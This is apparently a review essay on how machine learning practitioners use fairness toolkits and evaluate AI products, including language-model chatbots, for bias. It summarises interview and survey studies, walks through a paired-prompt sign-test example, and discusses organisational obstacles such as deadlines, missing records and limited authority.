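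*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) combined 11 think-aloud sessions, in which people describe their thoughts as they work, with a survey of 56 people. It describes participants who copied example code, reshaped their task to fit the toolkit, or dropped the sensitive attributes from the data. People can easily reshape a task without noticing. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its interest rates are fair might follow a tutorial on yes-or-no decisions, label every rate below 8% "good", and miss the difference between 9% and 19%.

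A year earlier, Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared the toolkits with what industry practitioners needed. They found that the toolkits were hard to combine with other software and had poor documentation and support.

In 2022, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners to find out whether toolkits change how people work. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. All 30 talked through building a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten who had not used either toolkit then had a tutorial on one of them and worked on a similar problem.

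Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, compared fairness measures and considered possible fixes. But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkit uncritically: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot. They calculated every measure without considering what each one meant, and accepted a model once certain figures, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good. One participant said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

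How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter as much as how long they had worked on it. All ten participants who had learned through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose measures to suit the problem. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at all the measures without reflecting on them. Four people had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits but mentioned no harms during the interview. A company that wants its engineers to use a toolkit well should probably have them discuss a real case with someone who knows the subject, not just send them the tutorial.

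The study cannot separate the toolkit's effect from the interview's because the newcomers always used the toolkit on their second attempt, after the researchers had questioned them about the first. One newcomer said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

### How the display affects the choice of model

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) showed 24 practitioners three models that flag toxic comments on a social media platform. Model A was trained in the ordinary way, model B for individual fairness and model C for group fairness. After each of four displays, participants chose a model to release.

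| What participants had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy on comments that mention particular groups | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Sentences in which only the identity word changes, such as "gay" or "white" | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Ten further checks that participants chose themselves | 38% | 46% | 17% |

Models B and C were almost equally fair. When the researchers changed the identity word in a comment, model B gave the same answer 74% of the time and model C 72%, compared with 50% for model A. The accuracy of B and C also varied between groups by about the same amount. Yet half the participants preferred C after seeing the group display, and only one did after seeing the paired sentences.

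People can reasonably change their minds after seeing new information. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the most recent one may have had extra influence. Even so, a toolkit's default screen probably affects which model a team releases.

Some disagreements were unrelated to the display. Many of those who chose model A wanted to catch as many toxic comments as possible, even if that meant flagging harmless ones. Participants also disagreed about whether the sentences were toxic. One sentence began "real americans? you mean", followed by "white", "gay" or "latino" men. Paired-input tests are based on the assumption that the answer should stay the same when the identity word changes, but some participants thought the answer could legitimately change.

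All these sessions took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI assistants can now write the code needed to use a toolkit, which removes some of the trouble with syntax and documentation. They also make it easier to produce a full set of fairness measures without understanding any of them.

### What later studies found

For *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 and found 1,096 public projects that appeared to use one of seven fairness toolkits. About half reproduced research experiments or contained teaching material. Only 20 were distinct projects that applied machine learning to a practical task.

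In those 20, developers mostly used the toolkits to measure fairness. They usually added the measurements early and rarely changed them afterward. They seldom used the algorithms for reducing unfairness, and those who did tended to add them late and remove them soon after. A measurement that stays the same could be a stable test the team still runs or one it has forgotten, and the code alone does not show whether anyone reads the results.

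Even 20 may be too high. Eight of the projects began between September and November 2024 and ended that December, and two of those eight have what looks like a university course code in their names. Some forecast air quality or stock prices, where it is not obvious who could be treated unfairly. But most companies keep their code private, so a search of public projects will miss most commercial use.

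*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of why practitioners adopt fairness toolkits, with 181 responses. People who expected a toolkit to help them in their work were more likely to intend to use it. Habit predicted both intention and actual use, but this is partly circular because people with a habit of using a toolkit already use it. The researchers gave priority to people who knew about fairness toolkits, so the survey does not show how many practitioners know about them.

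### Trying out the research tools

Fairlearn and AIF360 are unusually well supported. University researchers have also published many smaller tools. For *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to use 41 of these from a survey by Chen and colleagues. Two researchers independently spent up to two hours on each tool, imitating a tester looking for something to use on a project. They got only five working. The others had broken links, conflicts with other software, outdated code or too few instructions.

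| Tool | What it does | Instructions | Main limitation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTDD | Finds and removes unfair features from training data | Lack detail, though the research paper helps | Handles one sensitive attribute at a time | None since 2022 |
| Fairea | Weighs gains in fairness against losses in accuracy | Good | Expects data in a particular folder | None since 2021 |
| FairRepair | Alters models built from decision trees to make them fairer | Good | Slow with large datasets | None since 2022 |
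| RULER | Trains neural networks in phases to make them fairer | List the commands but explain little | Slow | None since 2022 |
| Scikit-fairness | Measures the fairness of many kinds of model | Good, with a website | Users must write their own program | Regular |

All five require some knowledge of Python programming and machine learning. Four work mainly with specific datasets, such as the census and criminal justice records that researchers often use, so a bank would have to adapt them before testing its own loans. None was built to help testers design and run test cases, and several, including FairRepair, are mainly for repairing models rather than finding problems in them.

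Abandoned fairness tools are risky to use because a later update to Python or another package can break them. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness projects on GitHub and found that some were much better maintained than others.

The figure of five out of 41 depends heavily on the trial's rules. AIF360 is among the 36 failures, although the researchers had to install it to run LTDD, and practitioners in other studies have used it. Fairlearn was not on the list. The trial is good evidence that most research tools are hard to start using in an afternoon, but a company that chose one of the two main toolkits would probably find it easier. Nguyen and colleagues also relied on their own experience and the documentation rather than asking testers who had used the tools.

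### Whether tools are missing, unknown or unsuitable

The practitioners interviewed by de Souza Santos and colleagues seldom used any of these tools. The specific tools they described were mostly general-purpose ones, such as generative adversarial networks and GPT models. One participant used a GPT model to find similarities between approved projects and make new registrations easier, which is not a fairness test. Another said that "the lack of specific tools for testing AI completely" had limited the team's checks.

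Of the 41 tools on Nguyen and colleagues' list, 27 work with tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, so a team testing a loan model has tools to choose from. None is designed for sign-language video, which one of the interviewees' projects used. But a team can use Fairlearn to measure such a system, because the three columns can describe almost any task. Testers could mark each translated clip as right or wrong, record the signer's skin tone, and compare error rates, though recruiting enough signers would be harder than finding the software.

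It is unclear from the interviews whether participants had heard of Fairlearn or AIF360, because the interviewers did not name any tools in their six main questions. Someone who says there are no suitable tools may have tried several or never searched. A company could find out whether a toolkit suits its needs by asking a data scientist to run one on an existing test set. If that takes a day and produces a useful comparison, the team was just unfamiliar with the tools.

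For testers, the more likely explanation is that the toolkits don't suit them. Testers often lack the programming and machine-learning knowledge that the tools require, and a table of error rates does not help them decide what to try next.

### Bita, an assistant for planning fairness tests

Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) present Bita, a chatbot for testers without that knowledge. A tester describes the system in ordinary language, and Bita searches a collection of fairness research for relevant passages. It then sends these passages and the tester's question to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which writes the answer.

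Bita lists possible sources of bias, looks for gaps in a test plan, and writes charters for exploratory testing, in which a tester investigates a product without a fixed script. Each charter sets the aim of one session. Bita does not run the tests or calculate any measures, so a team would still need a toolkit or its own code for that.

The researchers tried Bita on descriptions of two real products. For a sign-language translator, it flagged that the test plan had no older signers and no variation in signing speed. For a "smart lipstick" that uses AI, it suggested testing different skin tones, lighting conditions and camera resolutions, and checking whether people with limited motor control could use the product. A tester could act on all of these suggestions. Other advice was less specific. In a published screenshot, Bita reviews a plan for an appointment system and recommends tests by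 age, gender and language, which would apply to almost any product.

These examples show that Bita can produce relevant ideas, but not that it helps testers find more fairness bugs. No professional testers took part, and the researchers wrote a fixed set of prompts themselves. They also did not compare Bita with an ordinary chatbot, so the benefit of searching the research collection is unknown. Johnson and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

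The comparison of Bita with existing tools adds little. Bita meets all the criteria, but one of them, a chatbot interface that draws on fairness research, describes Bita itself. According to the text, 39 of 42 tools detect bias, but the accompanying table lists only 22 of 41 as doing so and leaves out AIF360, whose main purpose includes measuring bias. Ronnie de Souza Santos also co-wrote the interview study and the trial of 41 tools, so the three papers' agreement that existing tools don't suit testers is not independent confirmation.

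A more convincing trial would give two groups of testers the same system with known fairness bugs, let one group use Bita and the other an ordinary chatbot, and count the bugs each group found. It should also count false alarms, because checking a long list of plausible concerns can use up a team's testing time.

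## Testing products built on language models

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions and explains why it refused their loans. A toolkit can compare error rates only if the bank marks each output as right or wrong, but a question may have many good answers. An explanation can also be accurate but condescending. The chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The bank also probably bought the model from another company.

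*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers at Microsoft met these problems early. It draws on interviews with 26 developers and 332 survey responses, 182 of which covered language models. One interviewee said the hardest thing was agreeing on what counted as a bug. About two-thirds of respondents said they often had to repeat a test to find out whether a failure was real. Another interviewee said that after any change to the model or its instructions, "you have to go through everything again". The models of 2024 have since been replaced, but the bank's chatbot still writes open-ended text that varies from run to run.

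*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 practitioners about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Of those surveyed, 70% relied on written instructions to a ready-made model rather than retraining one, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### What the supplier reports about bias

A team that buys a model may find little published evidence that the supplier tested it for bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). On bias, Google's reports averaged 2.0, OpenAI's 1.5 and Mistral's 0.3. Reports on models released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.3, though the next quarter's averaged 1.1.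 The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, one of whom said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.

These scores measure how much a supplier disclosed, not whether its tests were sound. Even a thorough report describes only the model. The bank's chatbot also depends on the bank's instructions and documents, and either can change how it treats customers.

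### Why published benchmarks often went unused

Researchers have published many benchmarks (ready-made sets of test questions with a scoring rule) for representational harm. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, held between June and August 2024, with 12 people who measured such harm in products like search engines and chatbots. The participants knew of various published tests, but at most two participants used any one test. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), sorts the participants' difficulties into four kinds.

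| Source of the difficulty | What participants described |
|---|---|
| The published tests | Doubts about whether they measure what they should (11 of 12); too general for the product (11) |
| Working inside a company | A need for specific guarantees of quality (4); licensing and security (3); company policies (2); no time to search (2); pressure to have a test of the company's own (1) |
| Language models | The model may have learned the test questions in training (6) |
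| Representational harm | Needs more or different information than other harms (9), such as cultural context (6); less commercial reason to measure it (2) |

One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another had to write new tests because the published tests resembled casual conversation and the product was for the workplace. Several had trouble interpreting scores. One said that "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Some put off measuring a harm if they did not know how to fix it, which saves time but means the team doesn't learn how common the harm is.

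Many participants built their own tests from company data, and some used a published benchmark only as inspiration. Like the recommender engineers' home-made measures, a private test can match the product but may miss harms nobody on the team suspects. A private test is also less likely to be in the model's training data, but outsiders can't check it.

One participant's employer preferred a short list of cases that every new version must pass, such as "the 30 cases that should not fail". Such a list quickly catches old faults that return, but passing it is weak evidence that a fault is rare. A chatbot with a 5% chance of writing something demeaning in each case still has a 21% chance of passing all 30.

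When deciding whether to use a benchmark, most participants did not consider its reliability, meaning whether it gives similar results when repeated. Later work suggests that they should have. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, ran 13 models on two benchmarks. One was BBQ, which contains questions about people from different groups, sometimes without enough information to answer them. The researchers kept the questions the same but presented them in 22 formats, for example by numbering the answers instead of lettering them.

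On BBQ, where a score of zero is fair, the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 for bias about sexual orientation in one format and +0.005 in another. A team could therefore find bias or almost none, depending on the format. Across models and topics, format typically explained 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores. With 22 formats and five runs of each, chance alone would account for about 19%.

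Harvey and colleagues' 12 participants may be unusually dissatisfied, since people with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they had found online, which led to one interview. But Deng, Balayn and colleagues found a similar problem in their review of practitioner studies: companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines that still don't fit their particular applications.

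### From informal checks to repeatable ones

Teams without a suitable benchmark often start by trying the product and judging it by feel. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked on products such as a legal research tool and a municipal information service, and twelve described informal "vibe checks". The study is about evaluation in general, not fairness, but a team that tests a chatbot for fairness has to judge the same kind of text.

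Vibe checks are quick and can reveal faults that no existing measure captures. They are weaker for testing fairness because the team judges by its own reactions. One team gave a chatbot to a young Black woman, who said it seemed "really patronizing", which nobody on the team had noticed.

Some practitioners made their checks more systematic. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded marks out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet". The bank could do the same with customers from different groups instead of characters, and ask people from those groups to give the marks. Another participant turned what he liked and disliked in the outputs into a list of criteria. A third linked every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had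 broken.

Three participants used a language model to grade outputs. A model can grade thousands of answers, but it may be biased too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used 3,000 real transcripts to test 18 models that score the performance of call-centre staff. It measured how often a model's verdict changed when details such as the employee's identity changed. A bank could check its grader the same way before relying on it.

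### Asking the same question for two groups

In Boufaied and colleagues' study, the interviewee who used A/B tests to judge a chatbot also compared its answers about different religions. His team gave the chatbot the same query about Christians and about Muslims, and considered it fair if the results were equal. This is a paired-input test, which needs no benchmark.

Equal treatment does not always mean identical text. A question about fasting should get different answers for Lent and Ramadan. To check for harmful wording, testers could hide the words that identify the religion and ask several people to rate how respectful each answer is. Testers also need to judge which differences are harmful, not just count them. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, found that older characters were more often retired, which is generally harmless, and that characters with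 little education were more often politically conservative, which may reinforce a stereotype. The researchers asked people to judge which associations were harmful.

The chatbot's behaviour varied, so the interviewee's team sensibly reworded its queries many times while keeping the meaning. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* that a model might reject a blunt question about whether one group is superior but respond badly to a subtler one.

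The team then picked the queries for which the chatbot's answers varied least with sensitive attributes. If it used those queries as its test, the result was no evidence of fairness. Suppose testers try 40 wordings and the chatbot is ruder about Muslims in 12 of them. If they keep only the other 28, they can report no failures, but customers who use their own wording may still meet the problem about 30% of the time.

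It is reasonable to choose the best wording if the product supplies that wording. For example, if a bank's software turns each menu click into a fixed query, the bank should pick the query that works best, then test it on new cases. It can't choose the wording of questions that customers type themselves.

*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) describes rewriting each prompt up to four times until the model gave an unsafe answer, and discarding the prompts that never produced one. The remaining 262 prompts are useful for checking whether a repair works, but they would greatly exaggerate how often ordinary users see a failure. To estimate that rate, testers have to choose the wordings before they see the answers and report the results for all of them.

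### Working through 200 pairs

Suppose the bank's testers write 200 questions in two versions. In version A, the customer mentions a mosque, as in "I'm the treasurer of a mosque. How do I send money to a charity abroad?" In version B, the customer mentions a church. The testers send each version once and record whether the chatbot refuses to help. It refuses only version A in 18 pairs and only version B in six. In the other 176 pairs, it answers both or refuses both.

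If the religion made no difference, each of the 24 one-sided refusals would be equally likely to fall on either version, like a coin toss. An exact sign test gives the probability that 24 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to six:

p = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] ÷ 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.02,

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 24 tosses. Chance would produce such a split only about 2% of the time, so the bank has fairly good evidence that the chatbot refuses version A more often. The difference is 12 refusals in 200, or six percentage points.

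The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers had written only 20 questions and reworded each one ten times, they would have much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would provide, and would need to combine the results for each question before running the test.

The sign test does not show that the religion caused all 24 disagreements. The chatbot might also have given different answers to two identical questions. To find out how often this happens, the testers have to send each version again without changing a word. If a question has probability *a* of refusal in version A and *b* in version B, the probability that the two versions disagree is

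a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] + (a − b)².

The term in square brackets is how often the same prompt, run twice, gives different answers, averaged over the two versions. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents that make clinical decisions, calls this the floor. A real effect adds only the square of its size to the total, so a small effect barely raises it.

For example, suppose each question has a 9.3% chance of refusal in version A and a 3.3% chance in version B. On average, responses to the two versions will disagree in 12% of pairs, as in the bank's test, but responses to identical prompts will disagree in 11.6%. Without repeating prompts, testers might report 24 cases of religious discrimination, although chance explains most of them. If they compared only the two disagreement rates, they might conclude that religion made no difference, although the chatbot refuses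 version A almost three times as often. Testers need to know both how often responses to identical prompts disagree and which version the chatbot refuses more often when responses to the two versions disagree.

| Refused only in A / only in B | Disagreement between identical prompts | What the testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 18 / 6 | About 12% | The chatbot probably refuses A more often, but many single disagreements are chance |
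| 18 / 6 | About 2% | The chatbot probably refuses A more often, and changing the question caused most of the disagreements |
| 12 / 12 | About 12% | There is no sign that religion matters |
| 12 / 12 | About 2% | Changing the question alters the answers in both directions, so testers should look for a pattern in the pairs |

The baseline differs widely between models and tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements on six models, in which the recommended action changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not always remove this variation. In *Instability Floors*, one model that ran on a supplier's servers still gave different answers to the same prompt about 2% of the time. The bank has to send both versions of a question many times to find out whether the chatbot discriminates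 on that question.

The testers also need a second baseline, in which they paraphrase the question without changing the religion, because repeating identical prompts does not show how the chatbot reacts to harmless changes of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. On one set of medical cases, only five of 120 tests remained statistically significant against such a baseline. On a set of biographies, the researchers still found clear gender bias.

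### Turning a result into a repair

A team may not know what to change even when an evaluation result is sound. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap".

The woman who found the chatbot patronising had a valid complaint, but the team could not tell from it whether the fault lay in the instructions, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. A numerical score can be just as unhelpful. One participant asked what her team would do if its chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether answers are based on the documents the system has found. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product.

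A poor answer can come from the model, its instructions, its settings, the search that supplies it with documents, or a combination of these. One participant said that when problems emerged late, colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with them afterward.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies, based on their interviews and earlier research. Before building a component, a team should write down how the component is most likely to fail, how the team will detect that failure and what it could adjust. The team should also keep a shared record of what it notices and tries, and change one thing at a time. These suggestions are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

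To investigate a fairness complaint, the bank could ask several customers from the affected group to mark the sentences they found patronising. It could then remove the instruction to "explain everything simply" and rerun each question several times, so that it doesn't mistake random variation for a successful repair. If the marked sentences mostly disappear, the instruction was probably the cause. The bank would also have to check that the new version was still clear to customers who needed simple explanations.

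Someone then has to make sure the repair happens. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) included four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform and whose jobs already involved this kind of work. One ran the company's procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A compliance lead tested products before release and tracked findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and another participant classified how serious the failures were. A ticket with a named owner would let a team check whether anyone had dealt with the complaint about the patronising chatbot. Four people connected with one platform are too few to show how common such jobs are.

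## What keeps fairness checks out of the development cycle, and what brings them in

A team may know how to test a system for fairness but not do it, because colleagues want the time for other work. Practitioners in several studies described what usually takes priority, and some described how they got the testing done anyway.

### Features and deadlines come first

Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees what they do when fairness competes with other goals of a project.

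| What fairness competes with | How the 26 interviewees decide |
|---|---|
| Model performance, usability and deadlines | 16 leave fairness out of the decision, 6 treat it as negotiable, 4 treat it as a core value |
| Features that are still missing | 16 put features first, 5 put fairness first or give both equal weight, 3 ignore fairness, 2 decide case by case |

Many interviewees gave fairness a low priority because no client had asked for it. A data science manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". A software developer said his team had no such requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off".

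Suppose the bank hires a software company to build its loan app. The contract lists an application form, a credit check and a repayment calculator, and the bank will pay when all three work. Spending a day comparing approval rates across groups brings the company no closer to payment and may uncover a fault that takes weeks to fix. The company may therefore skip the comparison unless the bank asks for it, and the bank may not ask because it assumes that any competent supplier checks for discrimination.

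The counts probably include some projects where little was at stake. The interviewee who called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" worked with images and defined fairness as performing equally well across regions and weather conditions. Others worked on wireless communication and remote sensing. But the engineer who knew that her model kept failing to recognise dark-skinned people in Ecuador also said "we don't measure fairness", because her team's main concern was performance. The team therefore had no measurement that could show whether the problem was getting better.

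How highly practitioners prioritized fairness also depended on what they weighed it against. One software engineer in finance ranked usability above fairness, but fairness above missing features.

Interviewees who protected fairness did so in three ways. Some extended the deadline. An AI consultant said of fairness, "If I cannot guarantee it, I extend deadlines." This gives the team time to find and fix a fault, but the client has to agree, and a client who never asked for fairness may not see why the product is late. The team will have a stronger case if it can show a failed test and estimate how long the fix will take.

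Others delivered on time and told a supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. This is more honest than saying nothing and lets the client decide whether to use the product yet, but it doesn't help the people the system treats unfairly unless someone acts on the warning. In a useful notice, the bank's supplier would report that the model refuses 28% of qualified applicants in group B and 10% in group A, name the person responsible for fixing this, and give a date for the fix. If the supplier sends the same notice with three releases in a row, it is disclosing the problem instead of fixing it.

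One researcher thought about fairness before building a new feature only if the feature had some connection with it, and otherwise thought about it afterwards. This saves effort on features such as a new colour scheme, but someone has to recognise the connection, which may not be obvious. For instance, a feature that lets applicants upload payslips could disadvantage people who are paid in cash.

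The most direct remedy is to make fairness a requirement while the client and supplier are still negotiating the price. The bank could add a fairness test to the conditions for payment, alongside the working form and calculator. Boufaied and colleagues similarly recommend that, when planning a project, teams discuss which goals are likely to conflict and decide which takes priority.

### Too little time

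In the company that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied, one participant said that pressure for quick results had "impaired the critical analysis of the bias". Another said this pressure had kept the team from investigating some bias problems in depth. A third did not have time to test every variation of every scenario.

Fairness tests are especially vulnerable to time pressure because each added variable multiplies the number of cases. A team that wants to test a sign-language translator with four skin tones, three lighting conditions and two cameras has 24 combinations to cover. If the team postpones these tests until the product is nearly finished, any delay in development leaves less time for them.

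When Boufaied and colleagues asked interviewees what made fairness hard to apply, 12 named problems with data and only one named lack of time. Deadlines came up much more often when the interviewers asked about competing goals. A team that never planned a fairness test may not notice that it lacked time for one.

Experts who specialise in fairness face the same pressure. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 of them from universities and companies for *Pragmatic Fairness*, using recommender systems as the main example. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), gives a fuller account of the same interviews. One expert said product teams would express interest in an evaluation but ask the evaluators to come back in three to six months. Another pointed out that a company cannot test a model on 4,000 people from every country when it has to release the model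 within two weeks.

Some of the experts dealt with this by running fewer tests and choosing them carefully. One started with known harms instead of listing everything that could go wrong. Another had a standard list of 12 to 15 personal characteristics and would have liked to test every feature for all of them, but in practice tested only for those likely to reveal the most for the effort.

Checking only a few characteristics at a time is sensible if the selection changes. Suppose a bank's testers need half a day to check each of 12 characteristics and have one day for this every two weeks. They can check two each time and cover all 12 in 12 weeks. But if they check gender and age every time because those scripts already exist, they will never check the other ten, including disability.

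Starting earlier also helps. One expert wanted evaluators to join a project at the beginning so they could improve their tests as they learned where the risks were. If evaluators first see the product a week before release, the team will have little time to fix any faults they report.

### Too little knowledge

People who have never learned how a fairness test works cannot easily justify the time it takes. De Souza Santos and colleagues found that testers often lack this training. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, even people assigned to responsible AI work lacked expertise or training. Several surveys ranked this lack as the greatest obstacle.

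A manager who does not know how accuracy differs from equal opportunity may see that the bank's model is 85% accurate for both groups and conclude that further testing would waste money. Generative AI has widened this gap in knowledge because fair output is harder to define.

Some practitioners learn about responsible AI on the job, from mentors, colleagues and groups that share their experience. They get advice about their own product this way, but only if someone knowledgeable is nearby. Boufaied and colleagues recommend workshops for all new staff, repeated periodically, with team leads or human resources tracking who has completed them.

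Training completion records don't show whether staff can apply what they were taught. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, most engineers who received written advice on reducing bias did not follow it. A company could find out more by giving staff who completed the training the results of a model with a known fault, such as one that is equally accurate across groups but rejects qualified people from one group more often, and asking whether they would release it. If most of them would, the training has failed.

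### Missing and misleading records

Of Boufaied and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 11 kept fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Jira, which tracks tasks, or Confluence, an internal wiki. Ten had no official record. Four used specific documents, such as ethics approvals, and three saved records of the tests or queries they had run. Some people used more than one method.

One interviewee who had no written record said that everything was communicated in internal meetings. Talking is quick and lets people clear up misunderstandings, but a decision can be lost when the people who made it leave. Suppose a bank's managers agree in a meeting that approval rates may differ between groups by up to five percentage points. A year later, a new tester finds a gap of seven points, and a colleague remembers the limit as ten. Nobody can show what the managers agreed, so the product will probably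 pass.

The figure of 11 may make record-keeping look better than it is. One interviewee, for example, described a Confluence page that listed documentation for the company's AI products, but those documents may not contain a fairness measure or a limit.

A formal document can also have no effect on the work. The developer who described an officially approved ethics document also said his team had no fairness requirement, used no fairness techniques and measured only accuracy. He may have been thinking of different projects, but his answers are consistent with an approval process that never reached the people building the system.

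Saved test records make a result easier to check. A developer who tested a chatbot for religious bias kept a log of the queries the team ran and their results. Someone else could rerun those queries after a change. The log would be more useful if it also included the wordings the team rejected.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that documentation had become more common since 2022. In some companies, good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards employees' performance targets. This rewards work that people used to do without credit, but it can also encourage them to produce documents nobody uses. Teams still follow different standards, nobody clearly owns the documents, and models change faster than people can update the descriptions.

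### Too little authority and reward

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in five countries, including managers and staff outside engineering. Deng, Balayn and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to 2025, cite the paper among studies that describe insecure jobs in responsible AI and employees who prefer other work because it comes with more resources. The paper was an early account of a lasting problem. More than 120 of the reviewed studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

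Smith and colleagues describe three constraints that explain how this happens in practice.

**Competing interests.** Teams that build models want to release them quickly, and evaluators may slow them down. One expert thought this conflict was a good reason to keep the two groups separate, because evaluators who also had to release the model would be tempted to overlook faults. But another expert said that people who do not own the model can do little without the product team's support.

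A lack of power and access can keep evaluators from checking fairness. They often do not choose the definition of fairness they test. A product manager may choose it, or senior staff may set it according to each country's law. Evaluators may also lack demographic data or contact with users. One expert said that asking users about unreleased features was too great a publicity risk, even if the users signed confidentiality agreements.

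Practitioners have to win support for fairness checks. One expert said that even people who believe in fairness have other tasks that are more likely to get them promoted. Managers want to know how an evaluation will affect revenue, and they prefer measures they can understand quickly. This favours simple comparisons between groups, which are useful but can miss discrimination against individuals.

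Practitioners argue that fairness protects customers' trust, the company's reputation and its long-term profits. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found this argument to be one of the main ways of persuading leaders to pay for fairness work. It can succeed where a moral argument fails, but it gives a company little reason to protect people who bring in little money or whose complaints attract no attention. Some companies in the reviewed studies adopted ethical practices only when these suited their business.

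### When performance sets the limit

These incentives have their clearest effect when a company chooses between models. Three of Smith's 21 experts described making the system as fair as they could without letting a business measure fall by more than a fixed amount, rather than setting a minimum standard of fairness. One gave the example of limiting how far users' engagement with a social media feed could drop while the team tried to make the feed fairer to the people who posted there.

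Of the three loan models compared earlier, the current one is 85% accurate, with an 18-point gap among qualified applicants. One alternative is 84% accurate with a six-point gap, and the other is 83% accurate with a nine-point gap.

| Rule for choosing | Models that qualify | The bank's choice | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy may fall by at most half a point; then make the gap as small as possible | Current model only | Current model | 18 points |
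| The gap may be at most ten points; then make accuracy as high as possible | Both alternatives | First alternative | 6 points |

Under the first rule, the bank can report that it chose the fairest model within its limits, even though it changed nothing. The second rule lowers accuracy by one point and removes two-thirds of the gap.

A limit on how much performance may drop can be reasonable. If a change made the model approve many people who could not repay, it might harm them as well as the bank. But someone should have to justify the limit, as they should the tolerance in a fairness requirement. An engineer could show managers which models become available if they relax the limit by half a point or a full point. If only the business measure has a limit, a team can choose performance over fairness every time without failing a test.

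### The case for imperfect evaluations

Smith argues that evaluators should work within these constraints when they cannot remove them. Smith borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means accepting a good-enough result because people lack the time and information to find the best one. Smith's term for reaching such a result within a company's constraints is "pragmatic fairness".

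Part of the case for starting with a simple fairness measure is that a perfect evaluation is impossible. People disagree about what is fair, some measures conflict, and a system can be unfair in more ways than anyone can test. A team that waits for complete data and general agreement may never start. One expert noted that companies can replace a poor measure later.

The experts described several imperfect methods:

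- Complaints on social media or to customer service showed one team what to investigate. They describe real experiences and help persuade managers, but the harm has already happened.
- Test accounts let another team see roughly what a distant user might see. The team set one up for an imaginary nurse in Bangladesh, with suitable settings and interests. This needs no personal data, but the person running the account still may not know what a nurse in Bangladesh would find harmful.
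- The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a system distributes something, such as views among musicians, and requires no data on race or gender. A result of zero means that everyone gets the same number. It can show that a few musicians get almost all the views, but the result would be identical whether those few were all men or half of them were women.

Smith acknowledges that such shortcuts can make harm worse. A rough test may reassure managers who would otherwise have kept asking questions, or a team may adopt it temporarily and never replace it. This objection is serious because the incentives that led the team to choose a rough test will usually still be there a year later. An imperfect test is therefore easiest to defend when the team states what the test cannot detect and sets a date to review it.

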